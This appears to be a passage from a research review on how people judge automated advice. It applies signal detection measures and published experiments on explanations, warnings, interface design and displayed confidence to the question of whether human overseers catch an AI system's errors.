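Reviewers also have their own views of how serious errors are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions among the factors that affect how overseers interpret what they see. A participant who earns the same bonus for every right answer has no reason to adopt the threshold that a cancer clinic would want. A researcher therefore has to know what the participants were trying to achieve before calling their threshold wrong.

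### What the person and the system achieve alone

Most organisations want to know whether the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Berger and colleagues give a formula for this in yes/no tasks:

final accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − F_d) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × H_d

Here p_H is the person's accuracy without advice and p_AI is the system's accuracy. H_d and F_d are the hit rate and false-acceptance rate, calculated only from cases where the person's initial judgement disagrees with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues call H_d relative AI reliance and 1 − F_d relative self-reliance.

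The three terms cover the three ways to reach a right answer: the person and the system were both right from the start, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted right advice. The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer the system has confirmed.

Reviewer A was initially right on 140 of the original 200 cases, so p_H is 0.70. With p_AI at 0.80, H_d at 0.60 and F_d at 0.20, the formula gives:

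0.56 + 0.112 + 0.144 = 0.816

But A's actual accuracy was 80%. The formula gives 81.6% because it assumes that the person and the system make their errors independently. If they did, both would be wrong on 12 of the 200 cases (0.30 × 0.20 × 200). They were both wrong on 20, probably because some lesions are hard for both.

When errors are shared, the formula needs the person's initial accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. If these are q_R and q_W:

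final accuracy = p_AI × [q_R + (1 − q_R) × H_d] + (1 − p_AI) × q_W × (1 − F_d)

A's values of 0.75 and 0.50 give exactly 0.80. The overlap between A's errors and the program's can matter more than this. With the same overall accuracies and the same responses to disagreement, A's final accuracy would be 84% if A had never shared an error with the program, and 76% if A had initially made all 40 of the program's errors. In the second case, even perfect judgement about when to switch would only raise A to the program's 80%, because the two would never disagree when the program was wrong.

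*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines the same problem for a procedure in which a second person decides when the first person and a machine disagree. In its simulations, when people's decisions resemble each other's but not the machine's, the procedure can beat both the machine and a majority vote of people, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate than the people. When people's decisions resemble the machine's but not each other's, which the paper describes as highly unlikely, the procedure never beats both. A reviewer whose mistakes differ from the system's can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the system.

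The formula also helps set a threshold for disagreements. Berger and colleagues find that a neutral threshold is best when the person and the system are about equally accurate, and that people should lean towards accepting the advice when the system is more accurate and towards rejecting it when they are more accurate themselves. This follows from how often the system is wrong when the two disagree. For A, that is 20 of 60 disagreements, or 33%, compared with 20% overall.

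A accepts too little advice in disagreements. A leans towards accepting over all 200 cases (c = −0.77) but towards rejecting in disagreements (c = +0.29). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c for disagreements is about −0.63, which would raise A's correct decisions from 160 to about 165. Someone who looked only at the overall c might advise A to become stricter, which would lower A's accuracy further.

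People have less to add as systems become more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students look for weapons and other forbidden items in images of baggage, with a system that marked each bag "Danger" or "Safe". The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The combined d′, in task coding, exceeded the system's own by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. With the most accurate system, a more detailed alarm that also indicated uncertainty lowered the combined d′ to 1.87, below the system's own 2.56.

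These gains are rough estimates because each group had only six students. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, on the grounds that this person must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But such an experiment should be able to detect when a person makes the system's results worse.

### Equal accuracy from different behaviour

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally while pushing people in opposite directions. In their hypothetical example, a system is right 70% of the time and people accept half its advice at random. The hit rates and correct-rejection rates follow from their figures:

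| | Advice accepted | Accuracy | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One type of explanation | 30% | 60% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Another type | 90% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by 10 points. With one, people catch every error but reject more than half of the correct advice. With the other, they catch no errors, and their accuracy rises only because they accept more advice from a system that is usually right.

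Similarly, Mishra and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy in the used-car experiment to how often people followed the advice, not to how well they judged it.

Schoeffer and colleagues also work out how much advice people must accept to have any chance of beating the system's accuracy in a yes/no task:

share accepted > 2 × system accuracy − 100%

Each justified rejection adds a correct decision, and each needless one removes one. If the program is right 98% of the time, 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and someone who rejects 40 can at best gain 20 correct decisions and lose 20. A reviewer must therefore accept more than 96% of the advice to beat the program's accuracy. A rejects 106 recommendations and B rejects 212, so neither could have done so even if they had rejected all 20 errors. This limit applies only to accuracy, and rejecting more than 40 can still be worthwhile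 when missed errors have serious consequences.

People can also beat a system by luck. If 7 of 10 recommendations are right and a person accepts 7 at random, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18.3% chance that the final decisions will be more accurate than the system's. If a system is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person accepts 95 recommendations at random, the chance is about 31%. So a few successful rejections in a short session are weak evidence that a person can judge the advice.

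To compare studies, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, that shows where a person's accuracy falls between the worst (0) and best (1) possible for the amount of advice they accepted. Q needs careful interpretation because guessing doesn't always give 0.5. For example, someone who accepts 70% of the advice at random from a system that is 70% accurate has an expected accuracy of 58%. The possible range is 40% to 100%, so their expected Q is 0.3. A higher Q in one study than in another can therefore partly reflect how much advice people accepted. The measure d′ is easier to interpret because its expected value for guessing is always near 0.

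They also suggest replacing accuracy with an F-score, which combines the share of accepted advice that is right with the hit rate, and can give more weight to either. This works poorly when errors are rare. In the example with 20 errors, the F-score that gives extra weight to avoiding false acceptances (F₀.₅) is 0.98 for accepting everything, 0.97 for A and 0.95 for B. Because 98% of the advice is right, even a reviewer who accepts all of it scores well, and catching more errors barely changes the score. It is better to state directly how harmful each kind of wrong decision is.

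### Changing the threshold after each cue

The reviewer's best strategy can use a different threshold after each cue, as in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, rather than the single threshold assumed so far. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as a contingent criterion model, and *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the calculation for cases where all mistakes are equally bad.

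The model uses task coding, so the signal is a malignant lesion. After each cue from the program, the best threshold is:

c after the cue = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Here p is the probability of malignancy given that cue, and d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity without help. In the example with 200 lesions, p is 0.75 after "malignant" and 0.125 after "harmless". A reviewer with a d′ of 1 should use a threshold of −1.10 after "malignant" and 1.95 after "harmless".

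The reviewer's final hit rate is an average over the tumours that the program found and those it missed, and the false-alarm rate is a similar average over the harmless lesions:

hit rate = s × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − s) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

false-alarm rate = f × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − f) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋)

As before, s and f are the program's own hit and false-alarm rates (0.90 and 0.30), and c₊ and c₋ are the thresholds after "malignant" and "harmless". The calculation assumes that the reviewer's evidence and the program's are independent given the lesion's true state. Shared errors would reduce the benefit here too.

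Sorting the same decisions by whether the advice was right gives the two advice-coded rates in the last columns:

| Reviewer's d′ without help | Accuracy alone | Program alone | Best accuracy together | Hit rate on advice | Correct-rejection rate on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 80% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 84% | 80% | 89% | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The reviewer with a d′ of 1 uses the information perfectly and still accepts 78% of the program's wrong advice. Rejecting more advice would lower this reviewer's accuracy. A correct-rejection rate of 0.22 can therefore come from carelessness or from the best possible use of weak evidence, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

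The supplement also quotes an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the best combined sensitivity, assuming that the system's own threshold suits the team:

best combined d′ ≈ √(d′_person² + d′_system² − 0.3 × d′_person × d′_system)

Douer and Meyer's weaker students had a d′ of 1, and the system had a d′ of 2.3. Combining the students' judgement perfectly with the system's would give a d′ of about 2.4, almost no better than copying the system's light.

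### The hindsight objection

If an ideal reviewer accepts most wrong advice, it seems odd to call those acceptances overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, distinguishes two ways of judging reliance. In the outcome-graded sense, reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, while in the strategy-graded sense, it is appropriate if the system could be expected, at the time of the decision, to do better than the person. Hit rate and correct-rejection rate are outcome-graded. Fok and Weld consider outcome-grading problematic because the same decision can count as good or bad depending on luck.

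Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the objection into a method. They point out that the usual definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with advice do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, this suggests that they should follow the system more. Yet the same experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

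Their method considers only how people resolve disagreements between their own initial judgement and the system's advice. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the system's answer. Guo and colleagues compare the person's actual score with three others:

- The rational baseline is the better of two simple policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the system's.
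- The rational benchmark is the expected score of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better bet.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the expected score of someone with the same knowledge who must choose the system's answer as often as the real person did.

For example, suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about 100 lesions. On the 60 of a common type, the program is right 80% of the time. On the 40 of a rare type, it is right only 30% of the time, and nothing else indicates which answer is correct. Always following the program gives 60 right answers and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The best policy is to follow it on the common lesions and ignore it on the rare ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers.

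Even the best policy accepts wrong advice on 12 common lesions and rejects correct advice on 12 rare ones. An analysis that grades each decision by its outcome would count these as 12 cases of overreliance and 12 of underreliance, although no reviewer with the same information could expect to do better.

Now suppose the real dermatologist follows the program on 50 common lesions and 20 rare ones. That gives an expected score of 62. Someone who also followed it 70 times but chose the cases well would follow it on all 60 common lesions and 10 rare ones, for a score of 72. The gap between the dermatologist and the benchmark then splits into two parts:

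reliance loss = (76 − 72) ÷ (76 − 60) = 25%

discrimination loss = (72 − 62) ÷ (76 − 60) = 62.5%

The denominator is the most that combining the two answers could add to the better one alone. The dermatologist loses 4 right answers by following the program too often (70 times instead of 60) and 10 by following it on the wrong lesions. Advice to trust the program less would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. It would be more useful to explain that the program is weak on rare lesions.

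Reliance loss and discrimination loss resemble the effects of a badly placed threshold and of low sensitivity, but Guo and colleagues measure them in lost payoff. The difference matters when the person and the system are about equally good on a case, because choosing the "wrong" one then hardly reduces the payoff.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed it too often, but found that this caused very little loss and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the rational benchmark was barely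 above the baseline, so hardly anybody could have improved on the AI. In an experiment on predicting rearrests, asking people for their own answer first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss.

The size of the discrimination losses is uncertain because the rational benchmark is hard to estimate. If every case is unique, nobody can observe how often the system is right on cases like it. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each observed outcome as if the ideal decision-maker could have known it from the case, which brings back the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. They recognise that this gives an upper limit. They also grouped similar cases, which gives a lower limit, and report that their conclusions held.

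Discrimination loss also has several possible causes. A person may misjudge the system or their own ability. In the published version of the paper, Guo and colleagues add that researchers may have assumed different goals from those of the participants, so a decision that looks bad may be good by the participant's own standards.

### When the job is to catch errors

The objection is persuasive about blame, since it would be unfair to discipline a dermatologist for accepting a wrong verdict that any sensible colleague would have accepted. But the correct-rejection rate is still relevant, because a missed cancer harms the patient however reasonable the decision was, and an organisation that appoints an overseer wants to know how many errors will get through.

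If the rational policy is to accept everything, the overseer's decisions add nothing to the system's. Raees and Papangelis argue that following all the advice of an accurate system is mere compliance, even if it produces good results. Such compliance may be enough for someone who only wants the best average result, but not where a human check exists specifically to find failures, as some laws require.

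What counts as rational also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that, in the example with 100 disagreements, accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. On a common lesion, accepting the program's answer now has an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and rejecting it has an expected harm of 0.8. The best policy is therefore to reject the program's answer in all 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level falls from 60% to zero. When the two mistakes were equally harmful, an ideal reviewer accepted 12 wrong verdicts. Accepting them would now be a mistake in strategy as well as in outcome.

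Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this because its scoring rule can use any costs. The mistake is to judge an overseer by a benchmark that rewards only average accuracy. A study of oversight should calculate the benchmark using the organisation's actual costs and report it next to the two rates.

The comparison suggests what to change. If an overseer rejects 22% of wrong advice and the benchmark is 60%, training or a different threshold may help. If the benchmark is also 22%, the overseer is already doing as well as the evidence allows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* stresses that overseers need accessible, observable and timely cues to problems. Without better cues, such as another test or access to the patient's history, telling this overseer to be more vigilant would mostly lead them to reject more correct advice.

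## What experiments found when they measured both rates

Researchers have tried to help people judge automated advice better by explaining it to them, warning them about errors, redesigning the interface and showing the system's confidence. Few report sensitivity and response bias for people's judgments of the advice itself, but several give enough figures to calculate both.

### Plain advice in ten datasets

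The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues is the broadest evidence on what people do with ordinary advice. It covers over 41,000 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Some participants were specialists judging skin lesions or growths in the colon. Others were laypeople judging deepfakes, news headlines, product reviews, hotel reviews or whether an offender would be rearrested. Across the datasets, the automated systems were right 77% of the time.

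People and systems disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases they disagreed and the system was right, and in 13% they disagreed and the system was wrong. The hit rate and correct-rejection rate in this analysis cover only these disagreements.

Berger and colleagues compared two ways of settling a disagreement between a person and an automated system. In one, the person saw the system's advice and made the final decision. In the other, a second person who had seen neither answer judged the case.

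| | Person with advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the system when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Sides against the system when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Disagreements settled correctly, per 100 cases | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | +0.63 | −0.31 |

The last three rows follow from the averages that Berger and colleagues report. The second person isn't judging advice, so d′ in that column only measures how closely this person's answers track whether the system is right. This d′ is almost the same as for people with advice. The big difference is in c, because the second person sides with the system far more often. That leads to more correct answers, since the system is right in most disagreements. Somebody who took the system's answer in every disagreement would also have settled 21 of them correctly.

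Berger and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary advice to people using advice too little and not telling right advice from wrong well enough. On these averages, underuse accounts for most of the gap between the two procedures. But averaging rates over such different tasks can hide differences in sensitivity, and the balance between the two problems varied by dataset. For hotel reviews, the system was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so people could have done much better just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the system 84%. Response bias was already close to neutral for these reviews, and only a large increase in sensitivity would have helped.

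### How the analysis inferred acceptance

In six of the ten datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who changed an answer. In the other four, separate groups worked with and without advice, so for each case the researchers calculated the percentage by which disagreement with the system was lower in the group with advice. If 40% of the unaided group and 30% of the advised group disagreed with the system, the acceptance rate was 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

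This gives only a net figure, because people who moved towards the advice and people who moved away from it cancel out. Berger and colleagues also set the rate to zero whenever the group as a whole moved away. If everybody ignored the advice, chance would still produce small movements in both directions, and counting the movements away as zero would push the average above zero. They also set the rate to zero when everyone in the unaided group agreed with the system, which pulls the average down. The hotel-review dataset had only five unaided judgements per review, so chance movements there could be large.

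Some of these datasets also define "wrong advice" broadly. In the headline experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 responded that it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting "unsure" as wrong. An unsure answer is much easier to disregard than a confident mistake is to spot.

### Experience

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested how an AI's suggested BI-RADS categories (the standard scale for reporting breast images) affected the people reading the images. Berger and colleagues cite the experiment to support the claim that less experienced people may find it harder to tell right advice from wrong.

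Their own data don't show such a pattern. They divided people into three groups by unaided accuracy, using the studies in which the same people worked with and without advice. The strongest and weakest groups did not differ systematically in sensitivity or response bias. The weakest had the most to gain from following the system, but they were no more inclined to follow it than the others. However, a dermatologist who scores in the bottom third of dermatologists is still a specialist, so this comparison is weak evidence about novices.

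### Explanations

Berger and colleagues also analysed 16 conditions that they classed as explainable AI, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The data came from four of the ten datasets: beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and skin cancer. They found no clear overall pattern in how sensitivity and response bias differed from those under ordinary advice. Dermatologists' decisions were no more accurate with explanations than with the diagnosis alone.

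The 16 conditions differed in what people saw. In three of the hotel-review conditions, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but no verdict from the system. In another, they saw the verdict and the system's accuracy but no explanation.

The hotel reviews give a useful clue about how explanations work. Berger and colleagues compared each condition with the same benchmark, the procedure with an independent second person, so subtracting one result from another shows roughly how much each addition raised accuracy over a bare verdict:

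| Shown with the verdict | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The system's accuracy | 13 points |
| A heatmap of important words | 11 points |
| Example reviews | 8 points |
| A random heatmap | 7 points |

A random heatmap contains no information about whether the verdict is right, so if it raised accuracy, it most likely did so by making people follow the system more. That helps when the system is right 87% of the time and people alone are barely better than chance. The real heatmap did only about 3 points better than the random one, and each comparison has a margin of error of roughly 3 or 4 points. Stating the system's accuracy, which explains nothing about the individual review, gave the largest gain.

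### An instruction to stay sceptical

If explanations mostly encourage people to accept advice, a warning might encourage them to reject it. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this in *Interacting with fallible AI* with 131 people. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated images. Peters and Scharlau ran each task once in a laboratory and once online.

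All participants first classified 216 images without help. In a later session, they classified the same images with verdicts from a fictitious AI. The verdicts had a 90% chance of being right in the first and last thirds of that session. In the middle third, the chance was 75%, then 60%, then 45%.

Before the second session, one group read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. The other group got the same information with a more sceptical emphasis. They read that errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting less obvious ones. They were told to use the AI cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

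Peters and Scharlau used task coding, with one of the two image categories as the signal. They used a multilevel Bayesian model in which each person's d′ and c came from a bell curve for that person's instruction group. Before seeing the data, they assumed that the average d′ was probably near 0, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and that the average c was too, with a standard deviation of 0.95. They based these widths on the number of images. With 108 images in each category and the log-linear correction, d′ can't go beyond about ±5.2, so this prior covers every possible value within three standard deviations.

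They fitted the model separately to each session, then subtracted each person's unaided d′ from the same person's d′ with advice. A positive difference means the advice helped. They also calculated the difference separately for images with right and wrong advice. One advantage of the Bayesian approach is that the results include the extra uncertainty from having fewer trials with wrong advice.

| Change in d′ with advice (95% interval) | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
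|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 (0.82 to 0.95) | +0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) |
| Images with right advice | +1.5 (1.5 to 1.6) | +1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
| Images with wrong advice | −0.68 (−0.79 to −0.57) | −0.64 (−0.76 to −0.52) |

In their discussion, Peters and Scharlau write that the sceptical instruction did not change performance overall, with a small tendency to worsen it. This fits the figures better than their abstract, which says that the instruction worsened performance. People who got the instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that interval includes zero. Only one of the four sub-experiments, the shape task in the laboratory, showed the expected benefit, and the online version of the same task showed the reverse.

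Splitting d′ by whether the advice was right or wrong gives the hit rate and correct-rejection rate in another form, not two measures of how well people judge advice. When the advice is right, agreeing with it means classifying the image correctly, so d′ on those images rises with the hit rate. When the advice is wrong, d′ rises with the correct-rejection rate. Someone who became warier of all advice would gain less from right advice and lose less from wrong advice, which is the pattern in the table.

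The result can be recalculated in advice coding from the acceptance counts. With the neutral instruction, people agreed with 85.9% of right advice and 46.0% of wrong advice. With the sceptical one, they agreed with 85.1% and 44.2%. The instruction made almost no difference to d′ (1.17 neutral, 1.19 sceptical) or c (−0.49 neutral, −0.45 sceptical).

People in this experiment were much more willing to switch than those in Berger and colleagues' datasets. When the AI contradicted their answer from the first session, they gave its answer 74% of the time if it was right and about 35% of the time if it was wrong. They hadn't committed to an answer right before seeing the advice, so they had less to defend. But when wrong advice matched their answer from the first session, they still gave the opposite answer about a third of the time, so some of the apparent switches to the AI's answer would have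 happened without the advice.

### Warnings that reduced copying

Vicente and Matute got more encouraging results from warnings in their experiments on tissue samples. Telling students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made them follow fewer of the wrong ones. Their second experiment tested a general warning with no figure. All 198 participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

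The third experiment repeated this with 243 people, some of whom worked without any AI. In all three experiments, the AI always failed on one kind of sample, and participants later worked without it.

| | Followed wrong advice, no warning | Followed wrong advice, warned | Repeated the error later, no warning | Repeated the error later, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 ("20% wrong") | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
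| Experiment 2 (general warning) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI gave advice. Both groups made far more errors on those samples than people who never had the AI, whose error rate was 4%.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more of its characteristic errors than people who had never used it (24% against 6%). The warned group's rate, 15%, was not significantly different from that 6%. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and that comparison matters most for the claim.

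The general warning also had no clear effect on how participants classified new, ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias and unwarned participants classified 66% that way, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the warnings had different effects

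One reason is that the experiments compared different things. Vicente and Matute compared people who got a warning with people who got none. Everyone in Peters and Scharlau's experiment knew that the AI could make mistakes, so the comparison tested only whether a more sceptical emphasis had any further effect.

The tasks also differed in how much doubting the AI helped. In the tissue task, people could check a suspicious label by looking at which colour of cell was more common, and they rarely got this wrong without help. In Peters and Scharlau's tasks, people were right on only about two thirds of the images without advice, so a participant who distrusted a verdict often had no better answer.

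The pattern of mistakes may have mattered too. Vicente and Matute's AI always failed on the same kind of sample, and an alert participant could notice this. The errors in Peters and Scharlau's experiment occurred on random images.

None of this explains why the general warning worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment but failed during the assisted trials of the third, even though the task and the warning were the same. The third experiment added messages about whether the AI was switched on, but nothing indicates that these mattered. The simplest reading is that a single warning at the start does not work reliably.

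A repeated warning may work better. Peters and Scharlau point to an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance on a language model. That would make sense if people read an opening warning, find that most of the advice is good, and gradually stop checking.

### Interfaces with and without recommendations

Another approach is to change what the system shows. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, analysed data from 290 people who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a false theme. Each person did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it.

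A control group had no AI. Three groups got recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. One of these groups got the recommendations alone, another got them with explanations and signs of uncertainty, and the third got them with tools for exploring alternative interpretations. A fifth group used a hypothesis-driven design, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

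Benk and Miller used task coding, so a hit meant detecting a theme that was there. The control group had a c of 1.16, a strong lean towards saying that there was no theme. The other designs changed it as follows:

| Design | Difference in c from the control group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
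| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the designs. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations create a "hidden bias" by lowering how much evidence people require, even when accuracy stays the same. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their response criterion (c) was no different, so expertise did not seem to protect them from requiring less evidence.

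Accuracy did not change, but the shift in c would be expected to raise it only slightly. With a d′ of 1 and themes in half the sets, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise accuracy from about 60% to 62%. On average, everyone still leaned towards "no theme". If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and themes are present half the time, the best c is 0, so the recommendations moved people towards a better threshold.

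The evidence for designs without a recommendation is weaker than it appears from the p-values. The recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19 and the exploration tools alone by 0.09, each with a standard error of 0.06. Only the recommendation differed significantly from the control group, but the two effects differ by just 0.10. Each person also completed only ten test trials, which leaves very few cases for estimating an individual's threshold.

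### Whether a lower threshold means too much acceptance

In Benk and Miller's task coding, c measures how far people lean towards answering "theme present". The AI sometimes said "theme absent", so this result can't show that people accepted too much advice.

A lower c doesn't necessarily mean that people wanted less evidence. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16, and so detects about 25% of themes and reports a false one in about 5% of the other sets. An AI detects 70% of themes and has a false-alarm rate of 30%. If the person copies the AI on a random tenth of the sets and judges the rest by the same standard as before, the combined rates are about 30% and 7%, which give a c of 0.99 and a d′ of 0.92. This is close to what Benk and Miller found for recommendations alone.

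As with the skin lesions, people with identical results in task coding can also treat the advice very differently. Suppose two participants judge 200 sets, half of them with a theme, and both report a theme in 30 of the sets that have one and 7 of those that don't. The AI is right on 70 of each kind. The first participant reports a theme only when the AI does. The second often contradicts it:

| | First participant | Second participant |
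|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, task coding | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate, task coding | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Right advice accepted | 100 of 140 (71%) | 73 of 140 (52%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 37 of 60 (62%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The second participant says "theme" in 20 of the sets where the AI missed a theme, and never accepts a false theme that the AI reports. Both participants have a c of 1.00. To find out whether an interface leads people to accept too much advice, Benk and Miller would need to split the answers by whether the AI was right, but their reported results do not include that split.

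### A system that favours one answer

A system's errors can affect judgement more than how it presents its advice. Von Felten and colleagues had people diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever with help from a balanced system and from one trained mostly on dengue cases.

With the balanced system, 20 of the 46 participants scored above chance on both relative AI reliance (switching to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice). With the unbalanced system, none did, and 39 of the 46 mostly kept their own answers.

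However, the system's advice still influenced people even when they ignored it. The unbalanced system doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold after seeing the advice, compared with the balanced system. Part of this shift could have occurred in cases where the person and the system were both wrong. The two reliance measures leave out those cases, so people may have been less independent than their scores suggest.

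The experiment also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Participants read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases. Before seeing any advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, and influenza almost as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as neglect of the difference in frequency between influenza and colds, but not between dengue and colds. They also report that biased advice made base-rate neglect worse over time, while balanced advice reduced it.

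This was not necessarily a mistake, because following the stated frequencies could lower a participant's score in this experiment. The researchers generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the cases for the balanced system kept that even mix. A participant who relied on the stated frequencies and never chose dengue would therefore have been wrong about every dengue patient.

The change in reliance looks like a strong shift towards rejecting advice, perhaps with a loss of sensitivity as well. But the reported measures can't separate the two, because the task had three possible answers.

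### Displayed confidence

A system can also help by showing which of its answers are doubtful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, examine how well a system's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this metacognitive sensitivity.

A confidence score can be calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy on average, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and always displays "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't show which 20% of its answers are wrong.

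Li and Steyvers calculate the separation the same way as d′. They assume that, after a transformation of the scores, confidence in right answers follows one bell curve and confidence in wrong answers follows another of equal width. The separation, d, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

In the simplest version of their model, the person has the same known chance of being right on every case, p_H. The best policy is to use the system's answer whenever its displayed confidence implies a better chance than p_H. If p_AI is the system's overall accuracy and logit(p) means ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], the rates are:

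r = [logit(p_H) − logit(p_AI)] ÷ d − d/2

hit rate = Φ(−r)

correct-rejection rate = Φ(r + d)

Whenever the person doesn't use the system's answer, the chance of being right is p_H. The final accuracy is therefore:

p_AI × hit rate + p_H × [p_AI × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − p_AI) × correct-rejection rate]

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can use either of two systems:

| | More accurate system | System with more informative confidence |
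|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Separation (d) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Correct-rejection rate | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Final accuracy | 80.6% | 83.6% |

The less accurate system gives the better final result because the person can tell when not to use it. If a person relies only on displayed confidence, their d′ for advice equals the system's d, so better confidence scores directly raise sensitivity, which changing the threshold can't do. But if the person is only guessing, using the system's answer is always best, and confidence scores make no difference.

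Li and Steyvers tested the idea with people recruited online in the United States. Participants watched noisy animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common, with the help of an AI's answers and confidence scores. The AI's accuracy and separation varied between participants. Li and Steyvers report that better separation improved people's decisions, and that a less accurate system could lead to better results than a more accurate one.

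That is good evidence that people can use informative confidence scores, at least in a simple visual task. But the main outcome was final accuracy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that sensitivity to advice rose. The model also assumes that people know exactly how good they are at the task. The benefit would be smaller for people who overestimate their ability and ignore the system even when its confidence score is high.

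### Which changes affected sensitivity

The figures from five experiments are roughly comparable in advice coding. Those from Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment cover only disagreements, while the others cover all cases.

| What changed | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts with explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.31 → 0.38 | −0.31 → −0.56 |
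| Highlighted words (Schemmer and colleagues) | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.23 | +0.56 → +0.40 |
| Sceptical instruction (Peters and Scharlau) | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 1.17 → 1.19 | −0.49 → −0.45 |
| General warning, experiment 2 (Vicente and Matute) | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 2.8 → 3.1 | −0.9 → −0.6 |
| General warning, experiment 3 (Vicente and Matute) | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.32 | 2.8 → 2.7 | −1.0 → −0.9 |

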